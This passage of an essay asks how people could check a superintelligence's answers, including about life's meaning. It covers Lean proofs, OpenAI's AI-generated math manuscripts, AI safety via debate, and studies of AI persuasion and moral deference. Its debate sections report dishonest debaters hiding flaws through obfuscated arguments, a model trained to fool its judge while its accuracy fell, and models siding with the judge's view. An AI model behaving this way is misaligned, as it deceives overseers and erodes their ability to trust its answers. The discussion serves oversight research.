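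A superintelligence's readable explanation could differ from its formal proof in the same way. The proof would let people trust the theorem, but they would have to check the explanation separately.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, mathematicians suddenly had hundreds of machine-generated answers to check. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published the results as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. Some of the manuscripts are more than a hundred pages long.

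Fewer than half came with Lean proofs, though published counts differ. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes The Economist's figure of 127 papers. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives 300 results, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42 percent of the main results, citing OpenAI's own repository. The counts may differ because some count papers and others count results, or because OpenAI added more Lean proofs after the release, as it had promised.

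OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain problems, and it promised to fix them quickly. It described the manuscripts as raw research data, not finished papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that none of the three had a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, sometimes because of problems with the proofs.

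Lean catches mistakes such as sign errors, which a tired reader can miss. Machines that read proofs informally can miss mistakes too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that one AI model drafted and later repaired. Three more reviews by AI systems found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but a specialised checking tool called OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. The same tool found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed these mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

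That pattern may be common. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the results without Lean proofs.

#### A result that experts did check

The most celebrated of the model's manuscripts gives a claimed proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Riemann thought that every zero lies on the center line of the strip that contains the zeros. The claimed proof would rule out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip's width on each side. Mathematicians had previously known only that there was an empty margin along each edge, which got narrower farther along the strip.

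Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) reports that they broadly agree the result is correct. A companion manuscript, which people edited for readability, proves that a narrower margin is empty. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, believed on 22 October that this version was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

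Meanwhile, other mathematicians had begun to use the result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarizes the proof at length and then extends it. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) more cautiously treats the result as an assumption, and states that nobody examined the proof or its Lean version for the paper. If the assumption failed, readers would know which conclusions to give up. This seems a sensible way to use a machine's answers before anyone has finished checking them.

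#### Results that few people can read

Most of the manuscripts have received much less attention. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveys 38 of the 372 groups and lists several prominent proofs that it did not independently check. It also warns that some manuscripts depend on others that nobody has verified, as the two that relied on the sign error did.

AI-written proofs are hard to read even for specialists. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. A Lean proof could make him confident of the theorem, but he would still have learned nothing from the paper. Without one, he would have no check on the theorem either.

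On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof is published, nobody else can check it.

### A question with no formal statement

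Suppose a superintelligence gives the retired ferry captain a Lean file that proves "The captain's life is meaningful", and Lean accepts it. He should then look up how the file defines "meaningful". If a life counts as meaningful whenever the person living it cares about something, the theorem is true and almost trivial, and an objectivist will say it is about the wrong thing. If the file instead lists worthwhile activities, the captain will want to know who chose them. Lean can check either proof, but it can't determine which definition captures what he was asking.

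Computers have already been used to check an argument that matters to supernaturalists, the logician Kurt Gödel's formal proof of the existence of God, which starts from axioms about "positive" properties. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo checked a version of it by computer and confirmed that the conclusion follows from the axioms. They later reported that a program had found a contradiction that decades of human study had missed in the axioms of Gödel's own handwritten version. A superintelligence could check any precisely stated theory of life's meaning in the same way. But confirming that the conclusion follows from the axioms gave no new reason to believe in God to people who doubted one of those axioms, that necessary existence is a positive property.

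Mathematicians have agreed for more than 160 years on what the Riemann hypothesis means, though no one has proved it. The question of what makes a life meaningful has no agreed formal statement, and philosophers still dispute whether "meaningful" refers to one property or several. A machine could prove theorems about any definition people gave it, and people could check the proofs with near certainty, but they would still have to decide without a proof whether the definition was right.

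## Checking answers to questions that cannot be stated exactly

To choose between definitions of "meaningful", people would have to weigh arguments in ordinary language. Juries already do this when they decide whether a driver was careless, since there is no exact rule for carelessness. The jurors may know very little about braking distances beforehand, but they listen to two lawyers, each with a strong motive to point out the other's mistakes. A similar contest between machines might let people judge arguments they could never have produced, including some too long for them to read.

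### Checking one step out of 1,024

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest in which two AI systems defend their answers to a question in short statements and a human judge picks the winner. Training then rewards the winning system. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two machines debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first machine has no answer to that, the judge chooses Bali. Nobody has listed every argument about either place, but each machine made the strongest reply it could find, so this one line of argument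 is some evidence about all the others.

Debaters can also shorten a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a machine says that a sailing club's account holds £2,310 after 1,024 payments, and a rival says this is wrong. The judge is willing to check one payment but not all 1,024.

1. The first machine states the balance after 512 payments.
2. If the rival thinks this balance is wrong, it chooses the first half of the payments. Otherwise it chooses the second half.
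3. The first machine states the balance in the middle of the chosen half, and the rival chooses again.
4. After ten halvings only one payment is left, and the judge compares it with the receipt.

If all the balances are right, the rival can lead the judge only to correct steps. If the final balance is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and a rival that knows the correct balances can always lead the judge to such a step. Twenty halvings would be enough to narrow more than a million payments down to one.

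An argument in words can be halved in the same way if the machine can state what it has established by the halfway point. A superintelligence with a 1,024-step argument for restoring the boat could show the retired ferry captain ten intermediate conclusions and a single step. He might have good reason to accept the advice, but he would hardly understand the argument. Some researchers want more from debate. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes the hope that people will rely on an answer only when a human has fully understood why it is correct.

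Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the large set of exactly stated questions that interactive proofs can also handle. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge is a program applying a fixed rule to the finished debate. Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only" and say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie has to be tested in each setting.

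The judge also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake, such as the club's receipts. Without it, two machines could argue forever about whether a hidden coin landed heads or tails. In a debate about life's meaning, the last disputed step might be that rescuing a child is worthwhile even if it serves no further purpose. The judge would have no such evidence for that claim and could only use his own judgment.

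### When nobody can find the flaw

In the sailing club's debate, the rival knew the correct balances. In other debates, a rival may know that a conclusion is false but not where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano describe this case in *Debate update*. They had people debate questions, many of them about physics, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

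They illustrate it with a number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the range up to its square root and none in the upper half. Exactly one half contains a factor, so one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which. If the debaters keep halving the range, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row, and the remaining part is still far too big to search.

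Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. Their physics examples looked much more like honest arguments. They describe how a debater could construct such an argument for a false answer. The debater picks a related claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true, then argues from it. After doing this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

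The honest debater can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can make the same reply to a perfectly good argument, and checking a few steps may not show the judge which situation he is in. Suppose that a conclusion depends on all of 1,024 independent steps, and each is 99.9 percent likely to be right. The chance that they are all right is

0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36 percent. The judge could pick any step, correctly find it almost certain, and still be wrong to accept the conclusion. To be 95 percent sure of the whole argument, he would need to be about 99.995 percent sure of each step. As with the ladder of graders, this is too pessimistic if the errors tend to occur together, but few people could reliably tell 99.9 percent from 99.995, and hardly any disputed premise about life's meaning is as certain as either.

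The limits of human comprehension make the problem worse. A dermatologist can glance at a mole and be 90 percent sure it is harmless because she has seen thousands of others, but she might be unable to write an argument that a patient could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often in this position, and a superintelligence with its own concepts would be in it more often. It could explain its reasons without using those concepts, but the argument might become enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about computations. A computation may have a short version that an AI can judge, while the version a human can judge is too long for the AI to produce. People might therefore understand every step they were shown and still have no way to find a flawed one.

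### Asking for estimates instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to repair debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed versions in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. However, a debater in them has to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, and the argument's length was the original difficulty.

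*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of debate that no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. One machine, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks one part and labels its estimate too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains more the further off the estimate was. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimates.

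Suppose the prover splits a false claim into eight parts, one of which is false, and neither machine can tell which. The estimator can say that one part must be false, with a one-in-eight chance for each. If the prover picks a part at random, it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 1/8. If it repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to 1/64, so the prover gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

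Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. An honest prover is sure to win only if it can correctly answer every question about the parts of its argument, and if the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small doubts about its parts never add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

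chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fairly small number. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A sixth of all the studies could turn out to be flawed and the majority would not change, and ρ is 4. For a conclusion that depends directly on 1,024 steps, ρ is 1,024, so in the worst case a 0.1 percent doubt about each step is enough to sink it.

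This method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't tell them from the dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that people should be suspicious of such arguments anyway, which seems right. (The guarantee needed checking too. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and corrected the mistake.)

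Advice to the captain might well be stable. If fifty separate facts about him favour restoring the boat, several could be wrong and the advice would still be good. But famous arguments in philosophy usually depend on a few premises that must all be true. The argument from Mackie to nihilism, for example, fails if calling a life meaningful doesn't involve a claim about objective values. The method also assumes that the human judgment in the last round is correct. If a superintelligence had discovered that people are wrong about which lives are meaningful, it could lose the debate for saying so.

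### Experiments on debate

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers so that researchers can count how often the judges are right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results in its review. In 2022, short debates about a text did not make judges more accurate. A 2023 study found that debate helped when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't, and Khan and others found the same with AI debaters in 2024. Also in 2024, Kenton and others reported that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

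A superintelligence's advantage over people would come mostly from greater ability rather than access to a hidden text, so tests without a hidden text are more relevant here. Carro and colleagues ran such tests with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar science and technology such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Each person chose a statement before and after reading a debate, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. A comparison group talked to a single AI consultant, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true.

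| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| By a group vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements after debates are statistically significant. But random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, which is also an improvement on the starting 41.3 percent. The final 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing, though the groups did better. After a debate, judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

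Debate did not help AI judges as consistently. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, the small Google model that learned new words for kinds of answer, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. This is discouraging for plans to check a superintelligence with a series of weaker machines.

Another experiment tested whether style can change a verdict. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to repeat an early impression, use jargon, run longer or include logical fallacies. They rewrote the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and the changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side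 by 8.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 6.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI model, so jargon used at random would probably have less effect. But training a machine to win would select for persuasive arguments in a similar way. Something like this happened in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model both to solve mathematical problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In preliminary runs, the critic learned to write at great length and won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting it to 150 words solved this.

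When the solver trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic held to the word limit, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the real answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think avoiding the decline matters more than the two extra points, because people who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training. They also acknowledge that a word limit can keep a critic from making a subtle point. That could be a serious problem in philosophy, where 150 words may not be enough even to state an objection fairly.

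#### Debates without an answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) come closer to philosophy in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which uses 145 questions without known answers, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether to do one's duty or see a wrongdoer punished. They identified positions that four AI models held consistently, even when the wording changed, and then had the models debate each other in front of a weaker model.

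The models won more often when they defended positions they had previously held. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that arguing insincerely makes a model less likely to win. But when another model compared arguments in pairs, it gave higher ratings to those a model had written against its own position. And when researchers told a model beforehand that the judge disagreed with it, the model tended to choose the judge's side. A machine that behaved like this might answer a question about the meaning of life by telling people what they already believed.

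None of this shows whether the judge ended up closer to the truth, because nobody knew which answers were true. The experiments with known answers can measure accuracy, but they concern mathematics, science and detective stories, so nobody has tested whether debate makes people more accurate about philosophical questions. Researchers could start with the critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected, and check whether debates bring a judge's ratings closer to the experts' ratings.

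### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give a good reason to check a superintelligence's answer even when its case seems overwhelming. In their main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

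The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when their partner gave them false information. The correlation between the share of claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

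Being convinced is evidence for a conclusion only to the extent that a person would have been less likely to be convinced if it were false. Suppose the captain thinks that a theory of life's meaning is as likely to be true as not. A machine could convince him of it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. (These numbers are made up for the example.) Once he is convinced, the chance that it is true should be

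0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 0.53,

or about 53 percent. He may feel certain, but he has learned almost nothing. A less persuasive machine, which could convince him 60 percent of the time if the theory were true and 10 percent if it were false, would leave him with much better evidence, even though it convinced him less often.

Waiting might help a little. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so a faded opinion wasn't necessarily false.

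The participants heard only one side. In a debate, the captain would at least hear from an equally persuasive opponent, which would cancel some of the machine's rhetorical advantage. But he could also have to assess 74 claims instead of 37, which is another reason to limit how much each side can write.

### When several systems agree

People could ask several superintelligent systems and see whether they agree, instead of judging the arguments. Suppose three systems answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. When all three agree, they are therefore right about 98 percent of the time (0.512 / 0.520).

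But systems that learned from the same books may have picked up the same mistakes. Suppose that a shared mistake makes every system wrong on 10 percent of questions, and that on the rest each is independently wrong one time in nine. Each system is still right 80 percent of the time, but when three agree, they are right only about 86 percent of the time. Agreement among more systems would be less reliable still. When twenty agree, they are right only about 46 percent of the time, because without a shared mistake at least one of the twenty is usually wrong and breaks the agreement. Real errors won't follow this pattern exactly, but the example shows why counting systems can be worthless without knowing what they have in common.

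Some evidence suggests that the variety of judges matters more than their number. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues also put AI judges into panels, after giving some of them true information about the topic and others false information. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. When the seven judges were a mixture of models from three companies, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 16.5 percent of the time, but a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In the mixed panels, outnumbered judges were more likely to switch if their answer was wrong. The mixed judges also received different invented backgrounds, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

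This suggests that people should ask different systems separately before letting them confer. They should also be careful about asking one system to confirm another's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists known biases of AI judges, including a preference for longer answers and for their own. If two systems learned to write what AI judges like, each might praise the other's essay on the meaning of life for reasons unrelated to truth.

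How much weight agreement between systems deserves also depends on the answer. Three systems may all give the answer that people should love their families because it appeared in their training texts. Copying is a much less likely explanation if they independently reach the same detailed and surprising conclusion, which no human had ever written down. They could still have made the same faulty inference from the same texts, so it would help if one of them had been trained on quite different material, such as only texts written before 1900.

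### A record on questions people can check

People could also trust a system because it has been right before. If a machine correctly answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions of one kind, people can be 95 percent confident that it gets fewer than about 0.3 percent of such questions wrong. Few human experts have a record like that. But, as with Shulman's plan for picking the best reasoner, this result doesn't directly measure how often the machine would be wrong on a different kind of question.

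The machine may also have learned to give correct answers when people can check them and, as Barnes and Christiano warn, merely plausible ones when they can't. Its accuracy on questions people can check would then not show that its other answers are right. People could guard against this by asking some questions whose answers they know but which the machine would expect them to be unable to check, such as questions about the results of unpublished experiments. However, a superintelligence might be good at guessing which questions those were.

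A more useful record would come from questions close to the one people care about. Before the captain starts on the boat, the machine could predict whether he will still be working on it in two years, whether he will be glad he began, and what he will say he got out of it. If it made such predictions for ten thousand retired people and was nearly always right, the captain would have good reason to take its advice about what he will come to care about. If subjectivism is true, that is most of what he wants to know. An objectivist would reply that he could be glad for the rest of his life and still have spent it on something worthless, and the record would contain no evidence either way. A record on the purpose of humanity would be even harder to build, because no later event would show that any of the machine's answers had been right.

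## Whether an answer nobody understands could give life meaning

Suppose people solved even that problem and had excellent evidence that a machine was reliable about the purpose of human life. The retired ferry captain asks it for the meaning of life, and it replies that the meaning is X, something no human can form a concept of. He has learned that nihilism is false, since a reliable machine would not give this answer if life had no meaning. Whether he has gained anything more depends on what meaning is and on how much a person can get from an answer he takes on trust.

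### Meaning as making sense

The philosophers Alan Goldman, Joshua Seachris and Joshua Thomas think that to ask about life's meaning is to ask for whatever would make life intelligible. Thomas (2019) says in *Meaningfulness as Sensefulness* that the meaning of life is the information people need to make sense of it.

By that standard, X is not an answer. A traveller who can't read the script of a railway timetable is no more likely to catch her train, even though the timetable contains the time and other people could use it. The view also fits how people complain about their lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that people who call their lives meaningless are often saying that the story of their life has become unintelligible to them. An answer that only a machine could understand would hardly help them.

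Thomas also proposes a measure of how meaningful a particular life is, which is roughly

meaningfulness = richness × intelligibility,

where richness depends on features of the life such as its purpose and its impact. Because the two are multiplied, a life with a magnificent purpose would still score zero if it were completely unintelligible. Much then depends on who has to find it intelligible. The captain's life might make perfect sense to the machine and none to him.

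The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to this view. Most philosophers think that meaning is good for its own sake, but a life can make sense without being good in any way. For example, a biographer might fully explain why a man wasted forty years. Actions also seem to have meaning apart from anyone's interpretation of them. The captain's rescue of the drowning child mattered whether or not he ever fitted it into a story. And if "meaning" meant intelligibility, it would be a contradiction to say that something beyond all understanding gives life meaning, but that claim doesn't sound like a contradiction, though it may be false.

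These objections are fairly convincing about what makes a life meaningful, but they are weaker against Thomas's claim about what people want when they ask. X could be what makes lives meaningful and still be a useless reply to someone who hoped to understand.

### Sources of meaning beyond words

Some philosophers think that the deepest source of meaning has to be ineffable. Robert Nozick, who thought that a chain of meanings could end only in something unlimited, suggested that people could not describe it. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz notes that this idea had nowhere near the influence of Nozick's other work on meaning, but that David E. Cooper, Nicholas Waghorn and Guy Bennett-Hunter have recently revived interest in it. The argument that Cooper and Bennett-Hunter share goes roughly like this:

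1. A thing gets its meaning from something beyond itself, as a word does from the sentence around it.
2. So human life as a whole can get its meaning only from something beyond human life.
3. People describe everything in concepts that come from human life and its purposes, so nothing they can describe is truly beyond it.
4. So whatever gives human life its meaning is something that people cannot describe.

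Bennett-Hunter, in *Philosophical Defence of the Concept of Ineffability*, presents Cooper's version as an escape from two unattractive positions. One, which Cooper calls "uncompensated humanism", is roughly the view that human life answers to nothing outside itself. The other, "absolutism", is the view that people can describe reality as it is apart from any human point of view. Cooper instead accepts that there is something beyond human life and calls it a mystery.

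The third step looks wrong. The word "moon" comes from human life, but the moon would still be there if nobody had ever named it. The first step has the same problem as Nozick's regress, because a rescued child may be valuable without getting that value from anything else.

Even if the argument works, it offers little help to someone with a superintelligence. The machine's concepts would come from its own training and tasks, so the same reasoning would apply to them, and the source of meaning would be as mysterious to the machine as to us. If the machine claimed to have a concept of that source and to lack only a translation, it would be describing something else, which is ineffable only for humans.

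### Serving a purpose without knowing it

On most other theories, X could give the captain's life meaning without his understanding it, just as eating lemons protected sailors from scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C. If objectivism is true and X is what all worthwhile activities have in common, the captain's life may have contained plenty of X for years. On Susan Wolf's hybrid theory, he would also have to be drawn to those activities, but he can love teaching a child to row without knowing what makes it worthwhile. Learning that it contains X would not change how meaningful it was.

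Theories based on God's purposes give a similar result. A wartime courier can carry out a general's plan by delivering a sealed letter, and a person could likewise serve a divine plan without knowing what it is. But an old complaint against these theories is that being made for a purpose would degrade people, partly because they would be expected to defer to a superior being's aims. The complaint is stronger if they can't find out what those aims are. Nozick imagined that humanity's cosmic role might be to provide food for important travellers from another galaxy. If the captain understood a purpose like that, he could refuse to serve it, but he can't tell whether X is more like feeding the travellers or curing a disease.

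The captain could ask the machine whether he would approve of X if he understood it, and it might truthfully say yes. That would be reassuring, but Conitzer's doubt about ants applies. A captain who could understand X might be so different from the actual captain that his approval would be more like a stranger's.

Subjectivism is the exception, because a person can't love something he can't think about. At most, the captain could care about "whatever X is", as a child may care about what is in a locked box. But if subjectivism were true, the captain's life would get its meaning from what he loves, which he can generally think about, and a reliable machine would have named that instead of X. Its reply would therefore be evidence against subjectivism.

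### Taking a moral view on trust

The captain might just believe the machine. Philosophers have long argued about whether people should accept moral answers this way, and *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys the dispute. Suppose Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Nobody objects if she asks a knowledgeable friend whether animals can suffer and believes the answer. But if she asks whether eating them is wrong, hears "yes" and believes it without further thought, many philosophers feel that something is amiss.

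One explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify, since people disagree so much about morality. Hills does not think this is enough, because Eleanor has the same grounds for doubting her own judgment, yet feels she ought to think the matter through herself. The explanation also doesn't apply to the captain, because he knows that the machine is reliable. If believing the machine still seems wrong, there must be another reason.

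Hills thinks Eleanor lacks understanding, which consists of several abilities. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because farm animals suffer. If Eleanor understood this, she could conclude from the animals' suffering that eating them is wrong, and if someone told her only that it was wrong, she could say why. She could also do both in a similar case, such as buying fur. Her friend can't give her these abilities by saying "yes", just as he couldn't teach her to swim by describing it, because both take practice.

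Understanding would help Eleanor judge new cases, but Hills also thinks it affects how good her actions are. Immanuel Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change because it is his duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who does it only because somebody told him it was right. He does the right thing and may mean well, but he doesn't do it for the reasons that make it right. This would explain the contrast with medicine. An antibiotic works equally well whether or not patients understand it, but part of the value of acting well may come from understanding why the action is right.

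#### In defence of deference

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) replies that people rely on one another's moral judgment all the time and are often right to. A couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. They know those parents would happily pay, so their question is only about fairness, and they suspect that their own interests have biased them. A friend may also be better at spotting unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which takes practice, and points out that a beginner who defers to an experienced colleague may gradually learn to see what the colleague sees.

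Sliwa thinks the examples that make deference look bad involve some fault other than deference. In one, a man beside a lake calls a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save a drowning child, which is disturbing only because he needed to ask.

The essay *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) defends a middle position. It accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, and that understanding would be better, but denies that reliable testimony is therefore bad or should be ignored. Hills largely agrees about people who are not fully virtuous. Someone with poor moral judgment may do better to follow advice, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine may do better not to copy a temperate person who can. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can even produce understanding if the speaker and listener work together and the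 listener does not merely defer.

The middle position seems right, but in the best examples of good deference, people already have the concept that their adviser applies. The couple know what fairness is, and their friend only applies it to a difficult case. They could question the friend's answer, and over time they might learn to do without it. The captain has no concept for the machine to apply. Sliwa's defence therefore gives him a good reason to follow the machine's moral advice, but no way to believe anything definite about X.

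### Philosophy at second hand

Allen (2019), in *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?*, extends the puzzle from morality to philosophy in general. If a physicist says that black holes exist, it is reasonable to believe her. If an eminent philosopher says that free will is compatible with a universe in which earlier events determine everything, it seems odd to believe that just because he said so. John Locke compared borrowed opinions to fairy money, which turns to leaves when its owner tries to use it. (Allen notes that nobody who agrees with Locke can take Locke's word for this.)

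It doesn't help much if the philosopher adds that he has a compelling argument. Allen thinks a listener should still want to hear the argument and then judge it for herself instead of relying on his word. Allen tentatively suggests that philosophy may not aim at truth. That would explain why relying on his word seems odd, since even a reliable report of the truth wouldn't provide what philosophy aims at.

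A simpler explanation is that another equally eminent philosopher would say the opposite. If a machine that people knew to be reliable said that free will was compatible with determinism, that would break the tie. It would then be stubborn to keep treating the question as wide open, even though most philosophers would still badly want the argument. Nobody could give the captain the argument or a conclusion he could understand.

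#### Advice from machines

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) compares two approaches to deciding how much weight a person should give to a machine that outperforms human experts. On the preemptive approach, the machine's verdict replaces the person's own reasons. On the total-evidence approach, which the paper defends, she adds the verdict to everything else she knows. The difference hardly matters when the verdict fits her own reasons, but it can matter a great deal when the verdict is shocking.

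In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) doubt that a machine can give testimony. They argue that its assertions can justify a belief only if a person accepts responsibility for them. This is a sensible demand to make of a hospital that uses a diagnostic program. But if a machine has been right a million times, its next answer is surely some evidence even if nobody takes responsibility for it, just as a thermometer's reading is. Responsibility matters more when someone has to put things right after a mistake, and it isn't clear who could do that for a mistaken answer about X.

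Experiments suggest that people already defer to chatbots on moral questions without needing their reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 663 people in Britain everyday dilemmas. In one, they had agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then found they could get $300 online. A chatbot recommended the selfish choice. Some people saw sensible reasons for it, others only a restatement of the dilemma, and the rest nonsense, such as a warning that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated.

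Advice with sensible reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish choice, while the nonsense moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues think people check only whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. They had not predicted that the nonsense would backfire, so that result needs to be replicated. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people were similarly indifferent to reasons when deciding whether to sacrifice one life to save five.

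People seem to care about reasons when they choose whom to ask. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built three AI advisers for each of 121 people, based on a questionnaire about their values. For a person who put family first, one adviser might say to refuse a promotion in order to be with the children. Another would also say to refuse it, but because a bigger job might come along. The third would say to take it, because the money would help the family. When people chose which adviser to consult, they most often picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, which received 40 percent of choices. For new tasks, people chose to have no adviser 12 percent of the time if the adviser would only be consulted, and 38 percent of the time if it would act on their behalf.

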